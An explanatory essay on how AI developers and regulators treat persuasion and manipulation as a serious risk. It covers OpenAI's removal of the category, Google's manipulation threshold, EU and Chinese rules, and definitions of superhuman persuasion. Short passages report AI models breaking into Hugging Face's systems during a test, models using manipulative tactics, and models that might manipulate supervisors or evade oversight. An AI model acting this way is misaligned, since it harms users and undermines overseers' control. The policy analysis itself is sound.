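While OpenAI graded persuasion, the grade made little visible difference. GPT-4o, its main model in mid-2024, was rated just inside medium for persuasion and low for everything else. The reasoning model o1 also got a medium for persuasion that December. The *o3-mini system card*, a safety report on a smaller model, rates that model medium for persuasion, weapons and autonomy, and low for cybersecurity. The *Deep research System Card* (February 2025) rates deep research, a ChatGPT feature that searches the web and writes long reports, medium in all four categories.

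OpenAI could release models graded medium or lower, so none of these results required it to withhold one. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) noted that OpenAI's recent models were graded medium by the time of the revision. The next grade was for a "country-wide change agent", a level so much higher that models could have improved for a long time without reaching it.

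The launch of OpenAI's deep research is poor evidence that the persuasion category ever held a product back. OpenAI kept the model out of its API, the interface through which other companies build OpenAI's models into their own software, and an OpenAI paper implied that the company's work on persuasion was part of the reason. This was plausible, because an API makes it easier to automate thousands of conversations. But TechCrunch's *Why OpenAI isn't bringing deep research to its API just yet* reports that OpenAI then said it had worded the paper incorrectly and that its persuasion work was separate from the API decision. OpenAI also corrected the text.

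This record helps the case for removal, since OpenAI gave up a category that had never publicly constrained it. The category could still have been useful, though, because OpenAI wrote the critical grade for models that did not yet exist, and losing that grade would matter only if one appeared. The public also lost a regular measurement, because OpenAI no longer has to announce that a new model has moved from medium to high.

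### The critics and the best reply to them

The revision divided AI safety and security experts, and Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected several of their reactions for Fortune in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Shyam Krishna, who works on AI policy at the research institute RAND Europe, described the change more than he criticized it. He thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for its own usage rules, and he called AI's persuasive abilities in politics "still a contested issue".

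Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, argued that OpenAI had ignored context, because persuasion may be far more dangerous to children, people who know little about AI and those living under authoritarian governments. Her criticism is fair, but it applies to any single grade for all users, including the 2023 grades. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated media, thought OpenAI was wrong to downgrade the risk while language models were becoming more persuasive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies might drop a risk from their guidelines just as their models began to approach it.

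thezvi made the fullest case for keeping persuasion. He was content for ordinary fraud and propaganda to be other people's job, but he did not believe that any response from society could cope with a model at the critical level, even with advance warning. He thought the same of OpenAI's responsibility for the high level. In his view a company has to track such an ability long before it becomes dangerous, and a framework that admits only risks someone can already specify and measure will miss some of the worst. The 2023 version had treated "unknown unknowns" as a danger in their own right, and he regretted that OpenAI now planned to add new risks only once it knew about them.

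The best reply came from an AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, who spoke to Goldman and Kahn anonymously because his employer had not authorised him to comment. He thought it reasonable to deal with disinformation and other malicious persuasion through terms of service. He said persuasion is difficult to evaluate before release, and more amorphous and ambivalent than help with a chemical attack or a cyberattack. Researchers at Cornell and MIT found, for example, that conversations with a chatbot led people to question conspiracy theories they believed. A chatbot could presumably use the same skill to talk people into a conspiracy theory, but a developer who stopped training because a model had too much of that skill would also lose the benefit.

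This reply is strong against a trigger set at the level of today's models, because a threshold that a good public-health chatbot would cross is a bad reason to stop a training run. It is weaker against thezvi, whose main worry is a model that could persuade almost anyone of almost anything. Terms of service are little use against such a model. He and the anonymous researcher could both be right if OpenAI studied extreme persuasion as a research category and left everyday misuse to its investigators. OpenAI's published reasons do not rule out this arrangement.

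### The halt rule without persuasion

The halt rule came into play over cybersecurity in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached a critical level. The company had expected to update the framework before any model did so. A commentator had observed in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI had not yet worked out how it would respond to such a model.

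Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described the framework as having committed the company to pausing development at this point, but OpenAI paused only part of its work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models the company meant to release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Many other jobs involving Astra stopped until they met stricter security rules, but those that already met them continued. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the critical designation on 1 September and set out safeguards for a release.

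The threshold was only part of the reason for the slowdown. OpenAI also cited a July incident in which its models, during a test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The episode still gives some idea of what OpenAI gave up when it removed persuasion. The critical finding added to the pressure for a costly and public delay, though it did not stop all work on the model. A finding that a model was dangerously persuasive would no longer commit the company to any similar response.

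OpenAI might restore persuasion to its framework, which is changing again. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the document now that models were approaching its critical thresholds. In an announcement that day, OpenAI promised to bring its new safeguards together across training and deployment, but did not mention persuasion. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed in late September that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any large reinforcement-learning run. The company was still working on a framework to codify the practice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and again before public release.

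By the end of that month OpenAI was calling for limits that would bind its competitors too. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026), it wanted developers to prove that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each new threshold of capability. They would first have to show that they could monitor their models' behaviour well enough. OpenAI therefore accepts that some dangers justify holding back training, and it has come to put more weight on whether people can supervise a model. Such a test might pass a model that wrote propaganda when told to, though it would presumably fail one that persuaded its supervisors to give way.

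### What other developers did

Among the large American developers, only OpenAI adopted persuasion as a tracked category that could trigger a halt and then removed it. thezvi had praised OpenAI's 2023 framework partly because it included persuasion, which comparable documents from other laboratories left out.

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, deferred the question in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company recognised that highly persuasive models could be dangerous but judged the ability too poorly understood to make commitments about. This is close to OpenAI's position on measurement, except that Anthropic presented the matter as unfinished.

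Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI did not include persuasion among the main risks in the policies they published in 2025. Meta's framework, published in February, covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI credits that framework as a source for the five criteria it used two months later, and thezvi traces the requirement of instantaneous or irremediable harm to it. Microsoft and Amazon both listed weapons and cyberattacks. Microsoft also listed advanced autonomy, and Amazon added automated AI research. xAI concentrated on malicious use, such as help with weapons, and on loss of control.

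Unlike OpenAI, which dropped persuasion from its framework, these companies never included it. Their choices still lend OpenAI's decision some support, since several safety teams drew up lists of catastrophic risks and left persuasion off. But the lists are not independent, because the companies read each other's frameworks and share an interest in not having to stop training when a model is persuasive.

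European rules have since moved toward covering manipulation. When OpenAI revised its framework, some members of the European Parliament were complaining that a draft code of practice for the EU's AI Act had made testing for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary. The final code, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that signatories must assess, alongside cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains the list, and Meta refused to sign.

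OpenAI therefore has two documents that treat persuasion differently. OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 as an account of how it meets legal requirements. The Frontier Governance Framework defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behavior" and gives influence operations and election interference as examples. For each of the other three risks, OpenAI describes three tiers of increasing danger and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. Manipulation has no tiers or estimates yet, so no test result can require OpenAI to take any particular action.

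### State laws in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Its threshold is far lower than OpenAI's. A risk counts as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

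The harm must also come about in one of a few ways. The model might give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or escape the control of its developer or user. It might also, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The law does not list persuasion or election interference, and a slow change in public opinion would be hard to fit into a single incident.

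The law can still cover persuasion when it is a means to one of the listed crimes. Theft includes theft by false pretences, so a model that ran an enormous romance fraud on its own initiative could qualify if the losses were large enough. The fraud would not qualify under this provision if a human used the same model to write his messages and supervised it throughout.

New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered harms of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, caused through weapons of mass destruction or through a model's own conduct that would be a crime if a human did it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to California's. Both states define catastrophic risk in terms of weapons, crimes and loss of control, and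 neither includes a model's persuasive ability as a catastrophic risk in its own right.

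## The case for tracking manipulation and limiting deployment

A developer can treat manipulation as a possible cause of severe harm without promising to stop training over it. A manipulative model can't harm the public before it is released, and it would need many conversations to affect a whole country. The developer can therefore test each model, keep it from outside users if it manipulates too well, and release it once safeguards work. Meanwhile, training can continue to improve the model's skills in medicine or programming. Google DeepMind has worked out this position in the most detail, and regulators in Europe and China have written rules that partly resemble it.

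### How Google defines the threshold

*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced Google's Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked categories. The threshold is much narrower than Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) implied by describing it as a category for persuasiveness. A model reaches it only if several conditions hold at once, and Google gives no figure for any of them.

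The model must be able to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially". "Systematically" presumably means that it gets the same result repeatedly with different people, so one lonely user emptying his savings account for a chatbot would not be enough. "Substantially" refers to the size of the change. A chatbot that reliably moved people from 50 to 52 on a 100-point scale would probably fall short, however many people it talked to. A chatbot that changed what voters told a pollster but not what they did would probably fall short too, because the wording covers behaviour as well as belief.

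The change must also happen in "identified high stakes contexts", meaning those Google has picked out as dangerous, so persuading someone to switch toothpaste brands doesn't count. And it must happen over the course of interactions with the model, which includes arguing with a chatbot for an hour but not reading a leaflet it wrote. The threshold therefore seems to leave out much of the mass-produced propaganda that worried Goldstein and colleagues.

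Finally, the result must be additional expected harm "at severe scale". Expected harm is a harm's size multiplied by its probability. Suppose that releasing a model added a 1 in 1,000 chance of ethnic violence that would kill 20,000 people. The additional expected harm would be 20 deaths, even though the most likely outcome is that nobody dies. "Additional" means compared with a world without generative AI, so Google can't dismiss a danger at this step by pointing out that other chatbots already pose it. Google doesn't define "severe", whereas OpenAI defines it as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

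Google calls its manipulation threshold exploratory because research on manipulation as a severe risk is young, and it warns that the threshold may change substantially. Version 3.1 of the framework, from April 2026, kept the September 2025 wording. It also introduced "Tracked Capability Levels" to identify significant but less than severe dangers earlier. Google set these levels for weapons and misalignment but not for manipulation.

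### Why Google recommends only moderate security

Google recommends how well developers should protect a model's weights at each threshold, using a scale from the research institute RAND. The scale runs from level 1, meant to stop amateurs, to level 5, meant to stop the most capable states. Google recommended level 2 for manipulation in 2025 and raised it to "2+" in version 3.1. The plus means extra protection against insiders and well-funded attackers who don't work for a government. This can include background checks, a team that looks for insider threats, and staff who can respond to a break-in at any hour.

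Google argues against stricter security measures that would greatly slow down research, because it expects harm from manipulation to unfold more slowly and thinks society can defend itself against large-scale misuse. It doesn't list the defences, but obvious ones include journalists who expose a campaign, platforms that delete fake accounts and banks that question a strange transfer.

Google also recommends security level 2+ for its biological and cyber thresholds, so a manipulative model would get the same protection as one that helps with weapons. It reserves levels 3 and 4 for models that could greatly speed up or automate AI research.

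The argument from slowness fits some kinds of manipulation better than others. An electoral commission has time to respond to a hostile government that spends two years turning voters against it. But if chatbots persuade thousands of customers on a Friday afternoon that their bank is about to fail, the bank may be in serious trouble before anyone publishes a correction. Level 2+ also isn't designed to stop states, though a state is the most likely organiser of a campaign against another country's voters. A defender of Google's choice could answer that a capable state may build its own model or use a public one, so stealing Google's would add little.

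### What happens when a model reaches the threshold

For manipulation, as for weapons and cyberattacks, Google requires safeguards against misuse only before external deployment, not for internal use or further development.

If a model crosses the manipulation threshold halfway through training, Google's developers can keep training it as long as the weights are secure. Before a general release, they would have to build safeguards, such as training the model to refuse manipulative requests, monitoring conversations and closing abusers' accounts. They would then try to break those safeguards and write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. A governance body inside Google would have to approve the safety case. Google may make an exception for small releases to trusted testers.

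The threshold therefore adds safeguards and can block a release, but it stops training only if Google can't protect the weights adequately. It also does little about misuse by Google's own staff. Google thinks its ordinary controls, such as background checks and access limits, already deal with that risk.

The threshold concerns misuse by people, so it doesn't cover a model that manipulates its own supervisors either. Google handles that danger mainly through a separate level for stealth and situational awareness, which a model reaches when it might get around basic oversight. At that level, Google requires safeguards for risky internal uses, such as having the model build security systems, but not for further development.

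Google can also consider its competitors' models when deciding whether to release its own. If another company has already published an equally manipulative model with weaker safeguards, Google may judge that its own release would make little difference. That is reasonable for any single release, but if every company reasons this way, all of their standards will fall to the level of the most careless company's.

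### What Google found in its own models

Google has published manipulation results for several models, and none shows a model reaching the threshold. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a test on 610 people in Britain. Like Akbulut and colleagues, the researchers compared the effects of a chatbot with those of information cards. They gave the chatbot manipulative techniques it could use, and measured people's changes of opinion and their willingness to donate money or sign a petition.

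Gemini 3 Pro influenced people more than the cards did on most measures, but it did not do significantly better than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. It used manipulative tactics more often than the older model, both when told to persuade and when simply asked to help a user reach a decision, but this had no visible effect on how well it persuaded. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had not come near the alert threshold, let alone the CCL. Outside testers sent it about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy, and found a low rate of overtly harmful answers.

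Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that the largest odds ratio for belief change was 3.6, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro. Odds are the number of people who change their minds divided by the number who don't. The ratio alone doesn't show how many people the model persuaded, because that also depends on how many card readers changed their minds. If 20 out of 100 card readers did, their odds would be 20/80, or 0.25. An odds ratio of 3.6 would then make the chatbot's odds 0.9, which means about 47 out of 100 people changed their minds. If only 2 out of 100 card readers did, the same ratio would give about 7 out of 100 for the chatbot.

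The effect in the first case is large, yet Google DeepMind placed the model below the alert threshold. It didn't publish the score that would have triggered the alert, so outsiders can't tell how close the model came. The test also counts every change of mind, including those caused by sound arguments, so it measures how well the model persuades when manipulation is allowed rather than manipulation alone.

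Google's newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, is considerably more capable. thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes an executive summary in which Google could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, was approaching thresholds for cyberattacks, biological weapons, and stealth and situational awareness. The list doesn't include manipulation, which suggests but doesn't prove that Argon stayed below the manipulation threshold. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has about 14 pages on manipulation, including tests by outsiders, but its chapter on how well safeguards against misuse work has sections only on cyberattacks and weapons.

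thezvi complained that he often couldn't tell what the scores in the report meant. He also noted that developers increasingly run many tests and then make an overall judgment. In his view this works if a company takes safety seriously and fails if it only wants to look safe. The manipulation threshold is especially open to that problem, because it contains no numbers and Google can revise it at any time.

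Other developers have begun to test for manipulation. xAI left persuasion out of the main risks in its 2025 policy, but its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses harmful manipulation alongside weapons and cyberattacks. This may be partly because xAI had signed the European code by then.

### What Europe requires

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but following it is a recognised way for a company to show that it is meeting its duties under the AI Act. The safety chapter applies to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

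The Code defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. It emphasises long conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect. The definition is broader than Google's threshold in one respect, since it would clearly cover an attempt to manipulate a single defence minister.

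A signatory must work out how its model could contribute to such manipulation, test the model, and estimate how likely and how serious the harm would be. It must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must also involve outside evaluators in many cases, protect the weights, monitor the model after release, report serious incidents, and send the EU's AI Office a report on each model.

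The Code is stricter than Google's framework about development. Signatories promise to keep developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise they must take measures such as adding safeguards or withholding the model, then reassess the risks. An unacceptable result on manipulation could therefore stop training as well as release. But each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, and OpenAI, which signed the Code, has not yet set any tiers for manipulation. In practice the Code mostly obliges companies to measure manipulation and justify their decisions. The European Commission can go further under the AI Act and order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, all of which limit deployment.

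Since February 2025, the AI Act has also banned some forms of manipulation. Nobody may sell or use an AI system that employs subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The ban applies only if the techniques seriously weaken people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. The Commission's guidelines exclude lawful persuasion from both bans.

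The ban concerns what a system does to people, whereas the Code concerns what a model could do. A small company whose companion app pressures lonely pensioners into ruinous loans may be breaking the ban even if its chatbot is primitive and far too small for the Code to cover. A large developer whose model could sway an electorate does not break the ban as long as nobody uses the model that way, but it must still assess the danger under the Code. The ban makes it illegal to sell or use a prohibited system but does not stop training, because the Act generally exempts research and development done before a product reaches the market.

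### What China requires

China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover products that imitate a human personality and form an emotional connection with users, such as companion chatbots. The forum writers of 2020 and 2021 expected this kind of long relationship to be more persuasive than any advertisement.

The draft rules that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 prohibited providers of human-like AI services from using manipulative algorithms, misleading information or "emotional traps" to lead users into unreasonable decisions. Providers could not make it a design goal to replace users' social lives, control their psychology or make them dependent. They had to remind users that they were talking to a machine and suggest a break after two hours of continuous use. They also had to carry out a security assessment when they launched a service,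 and again if it reached a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

These duties concern a service and its users. A provider that breaks them has to fix the service, and under the draft the authorities could suspend the service in serious cases. They would not stop the training of the underlying model, whatever its score on a persuasion test. An inspector can check whether an app suggests a break after two hours much more easily than decide whether a model manipulates people "substantially". But the rules wouldn't catch a campaign that used the same model to write to officials under a false name.

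The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, come closer to a training trigger in their voluntary Frontier AI Risk Management Framework of 2025. The framework sets two lines for each serious risk, including large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation. The yellow line is an early warning, and the red line marks an unacceptable danger. Below the yellow line, a developer may release a model and monitor it as usual. Between the two lines, the developer must strengthen safeguards and control who gets access. Beyond the red line, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both.

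In the laboratory's tests that year, most models had crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and none had crossed a red one. A few months later, Google placed Gemini 3 Pro below the company's own alert threshold. The results are compatible because the tests and lines were different, but they show how much depends on where someone draws the first line. A line that most models cross leads to much more caution but does little to help a regulator identify which model is unusually dangerous.

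### When safeguards fail

The main objection to this approach is that safeguards on use disappear once somebody else has the weights. A thief can train a stolen copy to stop refusing requests, and so can anyone who downloads a published model. Google gives this as its reason for protecting the weights of dangerous models. Yet its framework allows it to publish the weights of a model above the threshold if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. A company's duty to protect a model's weights under the European Code also ends once the company has published them.

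Safeguards can also be weak while the developer still controls the model. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes how often models try to persuade people of extreme views. In August 2025 GPT-4o, Claude 4 Opus and two Gemini models tried nearly every time on controversial subjects and conspiracy theories, and less often on plainly harmful subjects. Later GPT and Claude models improved, while Gemini got worse. Google's published threshold therefore didn't ensure that its newer models tried less often.

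There is some evidence that safeguards can reduce a model's influence. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Finds Gemini Can Shift People's Beliefs and Spending* reports that Gemini was least persuasive about health in Google DeepMind's large human study. The researchers thought its built-in caution on that subject might be partly responsible, but someone who stole the model could remove that caution.

Defenders of deployment limits can reply that a manipulator with a stolen model still needs computers to run it, accounts to post from, and people willing to talk to him. A social network can delete the accounts and a bank can delay the payments without knowing which model wrote the messages. These defences work equally well against stolen models, published models and human fraudsters, and they don't depend on any developer's good behaviour. A simpler answer to open release is to keep the weights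 of any model above the threshold private, although Google has not promised to do so.

The reply is convincing for a model that persuades about as well as a good campaigner, because societies have some practice in resisting such people. But the defences depend on moderators, bank clerks and election officials, and a model at OpenAI's old critical level could persuade them too.

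## Whether superhuman persuasion can be defined

A rule that stops training when a model becomes a superhuman persuader needs a definition that two testers would apply the same way. It would have to specify what the model must do, to whom, and better than which humans. Of the five main candidates, two compare the model with people in an experiment, two come from the high and critical grades of OpenAI's 2023 framework, and one is Google's threshold for harmful manipulation, which doesn't mention human ability.

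Three invented chatbots illustrate how the definitions differ. A charity's fundraising chatbot tells people it is an AI, truthfully describes what a donation would pay for, and raises far more than a good human fundraiser would. A campaign's policy chatbot argues for a new tax with dozens of factual claims in each conversation, some of them false, and raises most people's support for the tax by several points. A scam chatbot poses as a widowed engineer, writes to lonely people every day for three months, and then asks them for money for an operation. Only 1 in 200 pays, but each victim loses £20,000.

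Most people would want a definition to cover the scam bot, exclude the fundraiser, and at least flag the policy chatbot as questionable. None of the five definitions does all of this reliably.

| Definition | Do current systems meet it? | Truthful fundraiser | Policy chatbot | Scam bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than an average person | Yes, in text conversations | Catches it | Catches it | Probably catches it |
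| Better than every expert tested | Yes, against debaters and canvassers in text | Catches it | Catches it | Unknown |
| Equal to a "country-wide change agent" | Nobody can tell | Depends on the reading | Depends on who uses it | Misses it |
| Able to move almost anyone against their natural interest | No | Depends on what "interest" means | Misses it | Misses it |
| Able to change beliefs and behaviour systematically where stakes are high | Google has reported no model that does; outsiders can't check | Leaves it alone | Probably catches it in an election | Depends on how many people it contacts |

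### Better than people

A model meets the lowest standard if its average persuasive effect is larger than that of randomly chosen people arguing for the same thing. Current systems meet this standard in text conversations about policy. OpenAI's old medium grade, which its models had already reached, set much the same standard.

But the average person is easy to outperform. Someone asked to defend a water policy she has never thought about will have little to say, while a model can recall the relevant facts at once and may beat her because it knows more about water. Most people would presumably also be bad at running a romance scam, so this definition probably covers all three chatbots and any competent maths tutor.

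A test against experts is harder to pass, but the result depends on which experts the tester recruits. Hackenburg and colleagues used champion debaters and professional canvassers, and acknowledge that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better. Their persuaders were also strangers to the people they tried to persuade, and nobody has shown that a chatbot is more persuasive than someone's own doctor or sister.

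Testing whether a model beats "every" expert also requires a statistical rule, because some experts will beat it by luck if enough take part. Hackenburg and colleagues made 318 estimates of individual persuaders' effects. If all the persuaders had been exactly as good as the AI, about 16 of these estimates would have been significantly better than the AI's by chance. Only three were, so there is little evidence that any of the persuaders was really better.

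Testers would also have to decide whether speed counts. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited their AI to the debaters' typing speed and message length, its advantage over debaters who had trained against it disappeared. Speed should count for a safety rule, because a propagandist has no reason to slow a chatbot down. But it might then be fair to let the humans work as a team, with one debater writing while three others look up facts, and a model that is superhuman against one debater might not be superhuman against the team.

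This definition covers the fundraiser, since AI also beat professional canvassers at raising money for a charity. The definition can't yet be applied to the scam bot, because that would require comparing the bot with professional romance fraudsters, which would be hard to do ethically. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which studies manipulative chatbots, warns researchers to avoid methods that could do participants lasting harm.

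The scam bot might also rob more people than the best human fraudster despite being a worse liar. The philosopher Luciano Floridi's idea of "hypersuasion" fits this case better than a comparison between individuals does, because it emphasises that AI persuasion is relentless, cheap, available everywhere and tailored to each person. A system could be superhuman in this sense even if it never outperformed an expert one-to-one.

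### A country-wide change agent

OpenAI's framework required a model to be as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" for a high grade, but gave no example of one. thezvi took the phrase to describe a level of skill. On that reading, a tester would have to measure how persuasive such a person is and show that the model is at least as persuasive. Nobody has tested the leader of a mass movement in a randomised experiment, and many of the obvious candidates can't be tested because they are dead.

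The phrase could also refer to results, since a change agent is someone who changes things. Under that reading, though, a tester could not confirm that a model qualified until it had changed a country, which would be too late for a rule about training.

A person's influence can be a poor measure of their skill at persuasion. Burtell and Woodside give the example of Upton Sinclair, who wrote *The Jungle* to win support for socialism but was more successful at making the public demand safer food. Influence on the scale of Sinclair's also depends on fame, timing and organisation, which a model doesn't have until somebody supplies them.

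The policy chatbot might qualify as superhuman based on its results if a national party put it on every voter's phone, but not if a parish council used the same model to argue for a car park. The fundraiser could qualify only on skill. A definition based on results would miss the scam bot, which could defraud thousands of people without changing public opinion on any issue.

### Almost anyone, against their interest

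Testing for OpenAI's critical grade requires no human comparison group, because the grade means getting almost anyone to act against their "natural interest", which no human can do. A tester would need to see an AI persuade nearly everyone in a varied sample to do something that was bad for them. Current systems clearly fall short of this. The AI that Hackenburg and colleagues tested failed to convince many people who disagreed with the position it argued for, even though changing their answer to a policy question would not have harmed them.

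The wording has a weak reading and a strong one. On the weak reading, there is at least *one* harmful action that the model can talk almost anyone into. That action might be as minor as skipping a dental check-up, which a persuasive colleague could perhaps talk people into as well. On the strong reading, the model can talk almost anyone into almost *any* harmful action, such as a minister into handing over state secrets. OpenAI must have meant something close to the strong reading, because it described such a model as a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states. But a test that used one or two harmless substitutes for harmful actions would provide little evidence of whether a model had reached that level.

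The definition also has to settle what a person's natural interest is. If it means money, a donor who gives the fundraiser £50 acts against her interest, and a truthful appeal that worked on almost everyone would be a reason to stop training. If it means what she cares about, the donation may serve her interest. The same problem arises when the policy chatbot persuades a rich man to support the tax. An accountant could tell him what the tax would cost him, but voters disagree about whether he would be better off living in a country that had it.

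*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reviews several ways to decide whether an influence has harmed someone. The simplest is to count any significant change in the person as harm, but people change anyway, and many changes are good, such as becoming better informed through a news service. Researchers can instead compare the person with how they would have changed without the AI. This requires assuming what the person would have done instead, such as using a rival company's product, which might have made their views more extreme. Carroll and colleagues expect any line between harmful and harmless changes to be politically fraught.

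They see some promise in asking people how they want an AI system to influence them, and later whether they approve of the change. The fundraiser would pass this test if its donors were still glad a month later that they had given. But the scam bot's victim may also approve for as long as she believes in the engineer, so the test has to be whether she would still approve if she knew how the bot had persuaded her.

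Put that way, the scam goes against her interest and the donation probably doesn't. For the policy chatbot, someone would have to tell voters which claims were false and ask them again. This is a reasonable account of a person's interest, and no official has to decide what is good for her. But the scam bot still wouldn't meet the critical grade, because 1 in 200 is far from "almost anyone".

### Systematic change where the stakes are high

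Google's threshold depends on whether a model's manipulative abilities would lead to additional harm at severe scale. Google doesn't compare the model with human persuaders, so a model could reach the threshold without being superhuman in any sense. A tester would have to observe large, repeatable changes in belief and behaviour, and also make a case that severe harm would follow.

The fundraiser doesn't qualify because it causes no such harm. The policy chatbot probably qualifies if it changes votes in a national election and the result is bad enough. It might still qualify even if it uses only true claims that favour the tax, because El-Sayed and colleagues list cherry-picking as a way to manipulate people's choices.

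Whether the scam bot qualifies depends on how many people it contacts. If it writes to 10,000 people and 50 of them lose £20,000 each, the total loss is £1 million. If it writes to 10 million people with the same success rate, the total is £1 billion. It isn't clear whether Google would call a success rate of 1 in 200 systematic, but the definition could cover a persuader that usually fails and still does great damage.

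Google's threshold therefore handles the three cases best. But a tester can't apply it by examining the model alone, because it depends on what people would do with the model and what would happen to the victims.

### Intent, covertness and harm

The definitions based on human ability leave out how a model persuades. A definition of manipulation might work better, but scholars disagree about what manipulation requires. In an influential account, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define it as intentional, hidden influence that targets and exploits weaknesses in how someone makes decisions. Carroll and colleagues break the problem into four parts: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

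Intent is awkward to apply to machines, but *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) points out that it need not involve human-like thought. Under its definition, which Carroll and colleagues also use, a system intends an effect if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective. If the scam bot switches from flattery to guilt whenever flattery stops working, it appears to be planning. This definition helps to distinguish systematic manipulation from accidental effects. Stricter tests require knowing the system's goals and how it represents the world, which are hard to determine for a language model.

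Requiring intent could also exclude the policy chatbot, which might make false claims because it gets its facts wrong. The voters would be just as misinformed as if it had planned to deceive them. For a safety threshold, whether the effect is repeatable matters more than whether the model intends it.

Incentives are easier for a developer to examine, because they come from training. A model has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward. Suppose a companion app rewards its model for long conversations. The developer can trace how the model's messages affect the user's loneliness, and how that loneliness affects the reward, and see that keeping the user lonely would raise the reward. But the model may never learn to exploit this incentive. It could also learn to manipulate people without any such reward, by imitating characters in novels. An incentive is therefore a useful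 warning sign, but it doesn't show that a model can manipulate people well.

Covertness is the feature that most plausibly belongs in a definition of manipulation. Carroll and colleagues argue that someone who knows about an influence and agrees to it has been persuaded, while someone who knows and doesn't agree has been coerced, which leaves manipulation to cover hidden influence. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* similarly defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective the user can't see. The scam bot hides its objective and identity, the fundraiser hides neither, and the policy chatbot openly argues for the tax but doesn't disclose which of its claims are false.

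However, some manipulation is open. If a mother sighs that she will spend Christmas alone, her son may know exactly what she is doing and still cancel his holiday. El-Sayed and colleagues cite counterexamples to the covertness requirement from the philosopher Michael Klenk, and *Strengthening the EU AI Act* treats covertness only as a good proxy for manipulation. It is also unclear how much a person must know for an attempt to influence them not to be covert. A donor may know that an AI fundraiser wants her money but not how it chose its arguments. Counting that as covertness would make almost every chatbot covert, because even a chatbot's developers may be unable to explain how it chose its arguments.

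True statements can manipulate people too. Carroll and colleagues imagine someone who doesn't want you to board a plane and tells you about real recent crashes. A fundraiser could describe a charity's one successful project and leave out the nine that failed. A rule that only prohibited chatbots from making false claims would not cover this kind of manipulation.

A definition of manipulation that doesn't require harm can be far too broad. Some researchers have proposed treating all intentional influence by an AI system as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues point out that this would include a system that chooses maths exercises to improve students' understanding, even though such a system is useful only if it influences them. But harm depends heavily on the person. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of an AI that persuades people to count calories, which may help one user reach a healthy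 weight but endanger another who is already underweight.

### A property of the model or of its use

A charity could run a fundraising chatbot on the same model that a criminal uses for a scam bot. The intention to steal comes from the criminal. The charity can make its chatbot less covert by adding a sentence that discloses who is paying for it. Harm depends on whom the chatbot talks to and what those people do next. Intention, covertness and harm therefore depend mostly on how people use a model, so they fit more naturally into a rule about deployment than into one about training.

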